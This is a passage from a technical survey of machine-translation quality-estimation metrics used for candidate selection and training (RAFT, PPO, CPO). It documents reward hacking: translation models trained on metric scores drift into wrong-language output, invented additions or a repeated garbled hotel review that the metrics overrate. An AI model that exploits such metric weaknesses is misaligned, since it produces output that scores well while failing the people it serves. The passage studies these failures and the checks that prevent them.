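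Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM ratings for 400 segments in each of six language pairs. Raters scored translations selected by a single metric no better than those from greedy decoding. MetricX-QE had predicted an improvement of 0.8 points, slightly less than one minor error per segment. A real improvement of that size should be visible across 2,400 segments, even with only one rater per translation. Kovacs and colleagues call this problem metric bias. When a method picks translations for their score on a metric, a rise in that score may be due to reward hacking and is weak evidence of better quality.

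One possible reason is that QE models judge fluency more reliably than accuracy. That would fit the 2025 WMT results, in which Sentinel-cand outperformed CometKiwi without access to the source. Among 128 candidates, several will usually be very fluent, and a score that depends heavily on fluency will favour them even if they are slightly less faithful to the source.

Human raters did score translations chosen by a group of metrics higher than those from greedy decoding. The method that worked was rank averaging, in which each metric ranks all the candidates and the one with the best average rank is chosen. The table shows this method applied to the four translations of the German sentence, with an invented third metric added.

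| Candidate | Rank by QE score | Rank by MBR score | Rank by third metric | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |

Metrics use different scales, so in a plain average of their scores, the metric that varied most would dominate. Combining ranks instead avoids this and limits the effect of a single faulty score. However much the QE model overrates D, it can only rank D first, and the other two metrics rank it last. But ranks ignore the size of differences, so a trivial gap between two good candidates can count as much as the gap between a good one and a very bad one. An ensemble also has to run every metric on every candidate, and the computation for any member that uses MBR decoding grows quadratically with the number of candidates.

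### Earlier human evaluations

Fernandes and colleagues had already found the result for single QE metrics in 2022, when they compared several selection methods with beam search using COMET-QE, an earlier reference-free version of COMET. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5 in four tests, two with large translation models and two with small ones.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
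|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Selection by COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Selection by a weighted mixture | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Weighted mixture, then MBR decoding | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

Translations selected by COMET-QE were rated below those from beam search in all four tests, although their reference-based COMET scores were higher. In a separate MQM evaluation of the English–Russian translations, critical errors rose from 49 to 80. The weighted mixture was rated above beam search in all four tests, though only slightly with the large models. It combined four QE metrics with the probability that the translation model gave each candidate, and Fernandes and colleagues tuned the weights on separate data to maximise COMET. The mixture's better results support the later finding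 about ensembles. The probability term may also have helped, since it penalises candidates with low probability under the model, much as the KL term does in reinforcement learning.

Freitag and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap between the two kinds of selection. Professional translators rated English–German output on a scale from 0 to 6. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT scored 4.67, but selection by two versions of COMET-QE scored 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the translations that COMET-QE selected were unrelated to the source. They had sampled without excluding improbable tokens, so the pool of 1,000 candidates included some very bad ones. They suggest that MBR decoding rejected these because they differed from the rest, whereas QE decoding has no such safeguard.

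One weakness of MBR decoding is that it depends on the quality of the pool. When the same researchers used a translation model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding still had a higher BLEURT score than beam search (70.5 against 69.7), but its human rating was lower (3.55 against 4.31).

A follow-up paper, *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023), gives the strongest human evidence for MBR decoding. With 1,024 candidates and BLEURT as the metric, MBR decoding beat beam search in MQM ratings for all four language pairs. For English–Chinese, the average penalty fell from 4.77 to 3.61.

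In the same data, all six English–Chinese candidate pools, each sampled differently, gave higher BLEURT scores and better human ratings than beam search. Among the six, however, the BLEURT ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the human ranking. The pool with the lowest BLEURT score, 67.2, had the best human rating, and the pool with the highest, 68.9, had the worst, with a penalty of 4.40. Both came from epsilon sampling with the same threshold, but the pool with the higher BLEURT score used a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. This provided a wider choice of unusual translations, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that selection then exploited weaknesses in the metric, which they call "reward over-fitting".

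### Large gains for English–Japanese

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) found much larger benefits from a single QE model, CometKiwi, which they used to select from up to 1,024 candidates. "Test-time scaling" means spending more computation on each output instead of training a larger model. The candidates came from five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of general-purpose language models. Four bilingual annotators used the ESA scheme to rate English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size.

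| Model size (parameters) | One random candidate | Best of 1,024 by CometKiwi | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5, slightly less than the largest model with selection. Fifty segments is a small sample, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model appears slightly worse than the 3-billion one before selection, which is unlikely to be a real difference. The gains of 16 and 23 points are too large to dismiss as noise, but those of 5 or 6 are less certain.

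By several learned metrics, the best-scored of about eight translations from the 14-billion-parameter model matched a single translation from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model used a quarter of the memory. In general, though, larger models gave better quality for the same amount of computation.

Tan and colleagues also compared selection with reinforcement learning by retraining Qwen2.5 with a larger CometKiwi model as the reward, following a recipe from Zhaopeng Feng and colleagues. For English–Chinese translation with the 7-billion-parameter model, this training raised XCOMET from 73.6 to 78.0 but lowered BLEU from 35.2 to 27.8. Picking the best of eight candidates from the model without this training raised XCOMET almost as much, to 77.0, and left BLEU at 35.8. The two methods used different QE models, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the expectation that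 selection optimises a score less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict may come from the baselines. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding. Suppose that true quality and QE score both follow normal distributions among a model's candidates, with correlation ρ, and that true quality has standard deviation σ. The best-scored of N candidates is then better than a random one by an expected

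ρ · σ · m(N)

where m(N) is the average distance of the largest of N normal draws from the mean, in standard deviations. It is about 1.0 for four candidates, 2.6 for 128 and 3.2 for 1,024.

If ρ = 0.4 and σ = 5 points out of 100, the best-scored of 128 candidates is about 5 points better than a random sample. But greedy decoding usually beats a random sample as well, because it never draws an improbable token. If greedy decoding is 6 points better than a random sample, the selected translation is about 1 point worse than the greedy one. The same QE model could therefore look very useful in one study and useless in the other. The lexical metrics fit this explanation. In the Qwen experiments, BLEU and chrF++ (a variant of chrF) rose up to 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, whereas chrF fell by 8 points in the Gemini experiment, where the baseline was already close to what the model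 considered most likely. Human ratings of greedy translations from the Qwen models would show how much of the gain remains when greedy decoding is the baseline.

The formula also predicts smaller gains where candidates differ less in quality. Small models produce many good and bad translations, so a QE model can bring a large improvement just by avoiding the bad ones. Strong models produce mostly acceptable translations, so the QE model has to make fine distinctions. This matches the general decline in gains, from around 20 points for the two smallest Qwen models to about 5 for the largest.

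CometKiwi seems weakest at making fine distinctions. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of how to build substitute references from machine output, rescored 25,824 WMT25 translations in seven language pairs that people had already rated. It found that CometKiwi and xCOMET "collapse among top candidates", while MetricX followed the human ranking of systems best. However, ranking systems well does not guarantee good selection, since MetricX-QE was one of the metrics in the Gemini experiment.

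Better QE models probably explain some of the difference from the older studies. The translations selected with COMET-QE were worse than beam search output, and CometKiwi is a later model with different training data. Better QE models cannot explain the Gemini result, which is more recent than CometKiwi. The studies also differ in language pairs and rating schemes, and none of the studies separates the effects of these differences.

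### Chinese instead of Icelandic

The formula assumes that errors in the score are ordinary noise, in which case more candidates can only help. Tan and colleagues found a clear exception in English–Icelandic, the one language pair in their study with little training data. As the number of candidates grew, chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while all the learned metrics kept rising.

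They illustrate this with a sentence about the oversight of prisons. With only one candidate, the output was garbled Icelandic and had a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The best of 64 candidates was still garbled and scored 0.36. The best of 256 switched to Chinese halfway through and scored 0.41, and the best of 1,024 was almost entirely in Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese text is a reasonable translation of the English. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the target language, so a good translation into the wrong language can easily score higher than a bad one into the right language.

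Averaging ranks would not necessarily have prevented this. Scores on the learned metrics in the evaluation rose even though those metrics used an Icelandic reference, so an ensemble of such metrics might well have selected the Chinese text too. A lexical metric would be more useful here, despite its poor reputation. If only a few of the 1,024 candidates were in Chinese, MBR decoding with chrF would have ranked them near the bottom, because they share almost no characters with the Icelandic ones. A simple language check before scoring would remove them with even less computation.

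## Training on the best-scored translations: the RAFT experiments

A developer can avoid repeating selection for every new translation by fine-tuning the model on the selected translations, so that it learns to produce similar ones at the first attempt. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tried this with several QE models and documented how it can fail. They used RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which Dong, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *RAFT* (2023) for language models and image generators.

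### The training loop

He and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on parallel data, meaning source sentences paired with existing translations. The RAFT loop that follows needs only source sentences:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences.
2. For each source x, sample eight translations y₁, …, y₈ from the current model at a temperature of 0.85.
3. Score all eight with the QE model and keep the winner, y* = argmax r(x, yⱼ).
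4. Fine-tune the model on the 1,024 pairs (x, y*), as if each y* were a human translation.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Only the order of the eight scores matters, so if all eight translations are bad, the model still learns from the one the QE model scores highest. Like reinforcement learning, RAFT trains on fresh outputs at every iteration, but it never trains on the losing candidates. Dong and colleagues offered an optional KL penalty, which He and colleagues left out. RAFT needs less memory than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once, while RAFT can generate, score and fine-tune in separate steps with one model loaded at a time.

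The experiments covered twelve settings. The two translation models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mainly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. The high-resource setting combined English–Chinese and English–German in both directions, with 2 million sentence pairs for the initial fine-tuning. The low-resource setting combined English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, also in both directions, with 200,000 pairs. In each setting, a single model learned all four directions together.

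The experiments used three QE models as rewards. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, and COMET-QE-MQM is the same model trained further on MQM ratings. UniTE-MUP can score translations with or without a reference, and was used here without one. The loop ran for 10 iterations with LLaMA-2 and 20 with NLLB.

### Three translations of a line about whisky

He and colleagues give an example from Chinese–English translation, scored with COMET-QE-DA, whose scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

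| Translation | QE score |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | 2.84 |
| The same line, followed by five invented pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" (German) | 4.58 |

The first translation is correct but has the lowest score. If all three were among the eight candidates, and none of the other five scored above 5.60, RAFT would keep the one with the invented advice and fine-tune the model to produce it. Without that candidate, it would keep the German one. RAFT could select the correct translation only if the model produced neither of the others.

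The score for the German text follows the pattern in the Icelandic experiment, where CometKiwi scored good Chinese above bad Icelandic, except that here the German text outscored a good translation in the right language. The score for the long version is harder to explain, because CometKiwi almost always penalised unsupported additions in the Greek test. However, COMET-QE-DA is an older model, and the Greek additions were single deliberate errors in otherwise normal translations.

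### How a rare fault spreads

Suppose a share f of the model's translations has a fault that the QE model always overrates. A faulty translation then wins whenever at least one of the eight candidates has the fault. If fine-tuning made the model reproduce the selected translations in exactly the proportions in which they occur, the share after the next iteration would be

f′ = 1 − (1 − f)⁸

Starting from one faulty translation in a thousand, this gives:

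| Iterations completed | Share of faulty translations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 98% |

Real training is slower because fine-tuning on 1,024 examples moves the model only part of the way, and some source sentences are more likely to trigger the fault than others. But the general pattern matches what He and colleagues measured. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were hardly noticeable in the early and middle phases of training, then surged. A developer who inspected samples after a few iterations could easily have concluded that training was working.

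Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this kind of loop mathematically. They had image generators in mind, whose users pick the best of several pictures and thereby shape the training data of later models. In their version the choice is partly random, and a candidate wins with probability proportional to e^r. If p_t(y) is the probability of output y after t rounds, then

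p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) · H(y), with 0 < H(y) < K

where K is the number of candidates. One round can therefore multiply the probability of an output by at most K, which is why a small K slows the process down. As K grows, H(y) approaches e^{r(y)} divided by its average over the model's outputs. The ratio between the probabilities of two outputs then changes by a factor of e raised to the difference in their rewards. For the whisky line with invented advice and the correct one, that factor is e^2.76, or about 16 per round.

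Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises towards its maximum and its variance shrinks to zero, so the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start. The proof assumes that the model can fit any distribution exactly. With large K, t rounds give the same result as maximising reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so each additional round in effect weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

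The theorem holds for any reward that meets its conditions, accurate or not. If r measures what people prefer, the loop converges on what they prefer, as the paper's title says, but if r overrates whisky advice, it converges on that instead. Ferbach and colleagues also show that mixing reference data into every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference distribution. He and colleagues did not do this, and after the initial fine-tuning their model trained only on its own output.

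### The collapse on Ukrainian and Czech

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, three of the four combinations of model and language group showed overoptimisation on the development data, as measured by BLEURT, the study's main measure of quality. In two of the three, BLEURT rose at first and then fell, so a developer could have stopped in time and kept a better model than the original. With NLLB on the low-resource pairs, it fell from the start. The test results for that setting, before and after RAFT, were:

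| Direction | BLEURT | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 83.1 → 85.2 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 73.2 → 70.5 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 57.3 → 73.8 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| Average | 59.4 → 41.4 | 71.2 → 73.6 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

BLEURT fell by 18 points on average, while COMET-22 rose by more than 2. When He and colleagues inspected the translations, they found that many were in the wrong language. The chrF scores of about 10 also show that the translations were very poor. But English–Ukrainian translations from the same model improved on all three measures.

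The average COMET-22 score rose mostly because of Czech–Ukrainian, where the score increased by 16.5 points as the translations got worse. COMET-22 fell by only 6.4 points for Ukrainian–English and 2.7 for Ukrainian–Czech, where BLEURT fell by about 30.

In the same setting, UniTE-MUP caused a slightly deeper collapse, with BLEURT falling to 39.4, and COMET-QE-MQM caused a milder one, to 51.9. He et al. tested the checkpoint that performed best on development data. They almost certainly did not choose it by BLEURT, which fell from the start of training in this setting, so a different stopping rule would probably have avoided much of the damage.

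### Why COMET-22 missed it

COMET-22 may miss that a translation is in the wrong language, even though its input includes a reference in the correct one. It works with embeddings from a multilingual encoder, which gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors whatever their language. Its input does not name the target language, and it was trained mostly on ratings of valid translations. He and colleagues suggest that COMET-22 and the COMET-QE models are similar enough to share this weakness. They also count untranslated copies of the source as wrong-language errors. Such a copy would perfectly match the source, which COMET-22 also takes as input.

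Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this weakness directly in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They took one online system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored them with COMET-22 against references in the right and wrong languages. With Ukrainian references, the Ukrainian translations scored 0.832, the Russian ones 0.807 and the Chinese ones 0.540. Even the Chinese translations scored higher than fluent Ukrainian sentences on unrelated subjects (0.472) or empty lines (0.329).

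A Ukrainian system that outputs Russian therefore loses only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The NLLB model started at 57.3 for Czech–Ukrainian, so its score could rise substantially if it replaced poor Ukrainian with fluent text in another language. Zouhar and colleagues advise developers to run a language detector, give wrong-language output a score of zero, and check the result with BLEU or chrF. The problem was already known in 2022, when Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou included wrong-language translations in *ACES*, a large test set for metrics. They recommended that metrics model the language explicitly instead of relying on multilingual embeddings.

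### The hotel review that suits every reference

BLEURT detected the collapse, but it can fail just as badly when it is itself the target. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained small translation models to maximise various reference-based metrics. They used minimum risk training, which generates a set of candidates (12 here) and shifts probability towards those with better scores:

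R(θ) = Σ P(y | x; θ) · Δ(y, y_ref)

The sum runs over the candidates for all training sentences, P is the model's probability for candidate y, and Δ is a penalty that grows as y's metric score against the reference y_ref falls. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise R.

When the English–German model was trained with BLEURT as the target, it began to translate unrelated sentences as versions of the same garbled German hotel review. The review praises the location and the staff, and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "helphelpful". The two most common versions accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. During training, BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative.

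Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the parallel training data, which explains where the model encountered such sentences. They suspect that BLEURT scored them highly because its own training data derives partly from similar texts. BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a different weakness. Models that maximised it for German–English repeatedly produced "Mallorca!". Models trained to maximise COMET or UniTE did not collapse in this way, though BLEU fell by 15% with COMET and by more than 30% with UniTE for English–German. Yan and colleagues caution that these metrics may have faults that the others in the comparison could not reveal.

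Two changes prevented the collapse with BLEURT. The first was to keep part of the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the reference word by word. Results were best when this loss made up 40% to 60% of the total. The second was to combine BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore (which matches words by their embeddings). With either combination, the model no longer gave the same output for different sentences. The ordinary loss requires references, however, so a developer who trains on source text alone would need a substitute for it.

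### RAFT with two rules

He and colleagues kept their QE reward and added two checks. Their modified method, RAFT+, replaces the reward r with

r⁺(x, y) = −∞ if |y| / |x| lies outside [L, U], or if y is not in the target language

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise

where |x| and |y| are the lengths of the source and the translation in tokens. (The paper prints the penalty with its sign reversed, but the intention is clear.) A penalised candidate cannot win against one that passes both checks. In the whisky example, the length check should remove the invented advice and the language check the German, which leaves the correct translation. Because RAFT trains only on winners, the model never learns directly that the rejected translations are bad. It simply stops receiving them as examples.

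For each language pair, He and colleagues set the length limits L and U to cover the most common half of the length ratios in the parallel training data, so the other half of those translations would fail the check. At least one of the eight candidates will usually pass, but the rule favours translations of typical length even where a sentence needs a longer or shorter one. The published algorithm does not cover the case where all eight fail.

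The table gives the average BLEURT score on the test sets. The first figure in each pair is for RAFT and the second is for RAFT+.

| Model and languages | Before | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
| LLaMA-2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
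| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

In the setting where RAFT collapsed, RAFT+ reached 65.9, compared with 41.4 for RAFT, and chrF rose to 49.8 from 39.5 at the start. RAFT+ did better than RAFT in ten of the twelve settings. Without the rules, RAFT still improved on the starting model in eight settings, including all six with LLaMA-2. With LLaMA-2 on the low-resource pairs and COMET-QE-DA as the reward, RAFT gained 11 points and the rules made no difference. This also appears to be the only combination with COMET-QE-DA that showed no overoptimisation during training.

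BLEURT does not show every problem. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, RAFT raised LLaMA-2's BLEURT on the low-resource pairs by 2.9 points but lowered its chrF by 0.9. With the rules, BLEURT rose by 6.2 points and chrF by 4.8.

After the initial fine-tuning, before the loop began, NLLB's Chinese–English translations had a chrF score of 15.2, compared with 46.3 for LLaMA-2, which suggests that many of them were not in English. Its Czech–Ukrainian score was also low, at 25.7. Wrong-language candidates were probably common from the start in some directions, and part of RAFT+'s gain may come from repairing damage done by the earlier fine-tuning. In the low-resource setting with COMET-QE-DA, the gain in BLEURT was largest for Czech–Ukrainian (11.7 points) and smallest for English–Ukrainian (1.1 points), which had been the strongest direction.

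The reward rose more slowly with the rules than without them. In one setting it fell while BLEURT improved, so a developer comparing the runs by reward would have chosen the worse one.

He and colleagues also asked professional translators to compare LLaMA-2's English–Chinese and Chinese–English translations before and after RAFT+. The translators judged the RAFT+ version better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Because these figures include ties, they show that RAFT+ seldom made translations worse, but not how often it improved them. The translators did not compare RAFT+ with plain RAFT or assess Ukrainian or Czech, where the rules mattered most.

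### What the model learned from its own output

In the low-resource setting, RAFT+ needed only about 10,000 source sentences. He et al. compared it with continued training of the same LLaMA-2 model on up to 3 million additional sentence pairs from the web, filtered by length and language. RAFT+ still scored better on the automatic metrics. They suspect that the web translations were poor and that the model could already translate better than its usual output showed.

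Other experiments support the second explanation. Larger NLLB models gained more from RAFT+ than smaller ones, and a model without general pretraining did not benefit, despite training on 80 million sentence pairs. The gains also levelled off as the number of candidates grew, and raising the temperature too far made the results worse.

In the Qwen2.5 selection experiments, by contrast, the largest models gained least. The two results are hard to compare because He and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT instead of human ratings, and their baseline was beam search instead of a random sample. A larger model may also generalise better from the selected examples, but this ability doesn't affect selection.

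### What the rules cannot catch

A translation can have a normal length, be in the right language and still be wrong. He and colleagues say that hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the source, remain hard to detect. They suspect such errors went undetected in the one setting (NLLB with UniTE-MUP on the high-resource pairs) where RAFT+ ended below the starting model. A wrong date or an unjustified masculine form would also pass the length and language checks. Language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text, where wrong-language output is a particular risk.

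A vague translation can easily satisfy the rules on length and language. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes models that learned to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source when rewarded for similarity in meaning. Adding BLEU to the COMET reward kept both scores rising together, but BLEU requires references.

How well the rules work also depends on the training method. When He and colleagues tried minimum risk training with a QE reward, it overoptimised as RAFT had, and adding the penalty did not make it converge reliably. Later reinforcement learning still has to guard against the same two faults. *Mending the Holes* (2026) adds a language check to its QE reward, and *PEGRL* (2026) adds a penalty for excessively long output.

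### One QE model as filter, reward and reranker

Training on a QE score does not always cause a collapse. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023; presented at EAMT 2024) used COMET-QE with one translation model, T5-Large, to filter the parallel training data, provide the reward for PPO, and choose the best of 100 candidates when translating.

The researchers used COMET-QE as a filter, scoring existing sentence pairs and keeping the best. A model trained on the 300,000 highest-scored of more than 40 million English–French pairs outperformed one trained on the full set, with BLEU rising from 31.5 to 35.6 and COMET from 78.6 to 80.5. Filtering with the score is safer than training on it, because the texts already exist and no policy can adapt to the score's faults. The English–French results for the other two uses start from the model trained on the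 filtered pairs.

| Method | COMET-QE | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data only | 13.5 | 80.5 | 68.1 | 35.6 |
| PPO with COMET-QE as reward | 17.7 | 82.4 | 68.1 | 36.3 |
| Best of 100 by COMET-QE | 39.1 | 82.8 | 66.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO, then best of 100 | 36.1 | 83.4 | 67.6 | 32.6 |

Selection raised COMET-QE by 25.6 points and lowered BLEU by 5.6, while PPO raised COMET-QE by only 4.2 and lowered none of the scores. Reinforcement learning therefore optimised the QE score much less strongly here than selection did, the reverse of what one would normally expect. This is probably because PPO trained on translations from beam search instead of random samples, so its training rarely included the strange outputs that a QE model overrates. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model. On a smaller English–French dataset of transcribed talks, selection did not lower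 BLEU.

The study is weaker evidence about QE as a reward than it seems, because PPO with BLEU as the reward raised COMET-QE to 17.5, almost as much as PPO with COMET-QE did. The two were also nearly equal for English–German (45.0 and 44.7). Most of the gain therefore does not depend on which score was the reward. Ramos and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the fall in BLEU after selection is as ambiguous as the fall in chrF in the Gemini experiment was on its own.

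They also measured how long each method took. For English–German, PPO training took 288 minutes, after which the model translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. Selection needed no training but took 183 minutes for the same sentences. At those speeds, PPO takes less total time than selection when there are more than about 4,900 sentences to translate.

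## Training on pairs ranked by QE scores: ALMA-R

RAFT discards seven of every eight translations it scores, so the model never learns what was wrong with them. Preference training also uses the worse translation in a pair, making it less probable relative to the better one. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that some of the same researchers had built from LLaMA-2. Scores from two QE models determined which translation in each pair was preferred. By most of the study's automatic scores, the resulting model, ALMA-R, was about as good as GPT-4, then the strongest language model for translation.

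### From three translations to one pair

Xu and colleagues took the source sentences from FLORES-200, which has 2,009 sentences for each direction. They used ten directions, going both ways between English and each of German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each source sentence had three translations: the FLORES reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA.

KIWI-XXL (the largest CometKiwi model of 2023) and XCOMET-XXL, called XCOMET from here on, scored all three without using a reference. Each has about 10 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the two scores, labelled the translation with the highest average as preferred (y⁺) and the one with the lowest as dispreferred (y⁻), and dropped the one in the middle. With invented scores, a triplet might look like this:

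| Translation | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 84 | 90 | 87.0 | dispreferred |
| GPT-4 | 88 | 97 | 92.5 | preferred |
| ALMA | 91 | 93 | 92.0 | dropped |

ALMA's translation would have ranked higher here on KIWI-XXL alone, but its combined score is half a point lower. Training uses only the order of the pair, not the scores.

Both translations in a pair are usually good because Xu and colleagues wanted the model to learn from near misses, such as a translation that is fluent and accurate but leaves out a detail. They built about 20,000 pairs this way and added roughly 2,000 English–German and English–Chinese sentences for which human evaluators had chosen between Google Translate and GPT-4.

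### How often the reference lost

Before training, Xu and colleagues compared the references with the two models' translations. Each percentage is the share of sentences for which that model's translation scored higher than the reference.

| Direction | Translation | KIWI-XXL | Beat the reference | XCOMET | Beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | Reference | 85.31 | – | 88.82 | – |
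| | ALMA | 88.33 | 73% | 92.68 | 60% |
| | GPT-4 | 89.21 | 79% | 94.66 | 54% |
| From English | Reference | 87.85 | – | 94.42 | – |
| | ALMA | 85.62 | 42% | 93.07 | 35% |
| | GPT-4 | 87.30 | 49% | 94.21 | 38% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that human-written references are often worse than the output of strong models, and illustrate this with a Chinese sentence about Michel Martelly, then president of Haiti. The English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." In GPT-4's translation, Martelly has been "selected for Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)" for the fifth time in four years. They consider the reference flawed because it omits the council's full name.

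When FLORES is used to test translation into English, however, the reference is the original text and the source is a human translation of it. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe taking all the benchmark's sentences from English Wikimedia sites and having professionals translate them into the other languages.

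The original also appears to be right. *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council*, an early 2015 article by the American think tank CEPR, calls the council formed that January the fourth since Martelly became president in 2011. The count differs by one, but CEPs were clearly councils formed under Martelly, not bodies that anyone selected him for. The Chinese translator misunderstood the sentence, and GPT-4 translated the mistake faithfully. ALMA's version, in which the council selects Martelly, doesn't match the Chinese either. The missing full name was probably in an earlier sentence, since Goyal and colleagues usually took three to five consecutive sentences from an article.

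A QE model that compares the English with the Chinese should score GPT-4's version higher, and the pair is still useful because it teaches a model to translate what the source says. But the example does not show a bad human translation into English, and the same doubt applies to the upper half of the table. Any error or liberty in the FLORES translator's work counts against the English original, while a machine translation can follow the translated source closely. In the other direction, where the references are translations, they had higher average scores than both models and lost less than half the time.

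They still lost often, and FLORES translations contain errors. According to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), reviewers of the first version checked a 20% sample for each language and treated a score of 90 out of 100 as acceptable. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced FLORES-200, lists mistranslation and unnatural wording as the most common remaining errors. Quality also varies between languages. In a later check of four languages that ALMA does not cover, *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports 13 critical errors in Jinghpaw (a language of northern Myanmar), 4 in Japanese, 1 in South Azerbaijani and none in Asante Twi. The annotators judged 34 of the Japanese translations correct, but only one of the Jinghpaw translations.

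### From DPO to CPO

Xu and colleagues derived their training method from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed as a replacement for reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the same objective, a high reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

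π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over all possible outputs, but the equation can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

DPO then assumes that the probability of y⁺ winning a comparison against y⁻ is σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is the assumption behind ReMedy's loss as well. Z(x) depends only on the source, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute, and the loss for one pair is

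L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Minimising this loss over a fixed set of pairs replaces both a reward model and sampling during training. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly affect each update more than pairs it already ranks correctly.

DPO has to run π₀ next to the policy, which doubles the memory for the models and the computation for each forward pass. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing π₀ with a uniform distribution U, which gives every output the same probability. The two π₀ terms then cancel, leaving

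L_prefer = −log σ( β · log π(y⁺ | x) − β · log π(y⁻ | x) )

They justify the replacement with a theorem. Suppose that the reference model is an ideal policy π_w that always produces the preferred translation, so that π_w(y⁺ | x) = 1. Write a for π(y⁺ | x)^β, b for π(y⁻ | x)^β and c for π_w(y⁻ | x)^β. The DPO loss with π_w as the reference model is then

−log( ac / (ac + b) ) = −log a − log c + log(ac + b)

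The term −log c is constant with respect to the model being trained, so it can be ignored. Since c is at most 1, the remaining terms are at most −log a + log(a + b), which equals L_prefer. Lowering L_prefer therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, apart from the constant.

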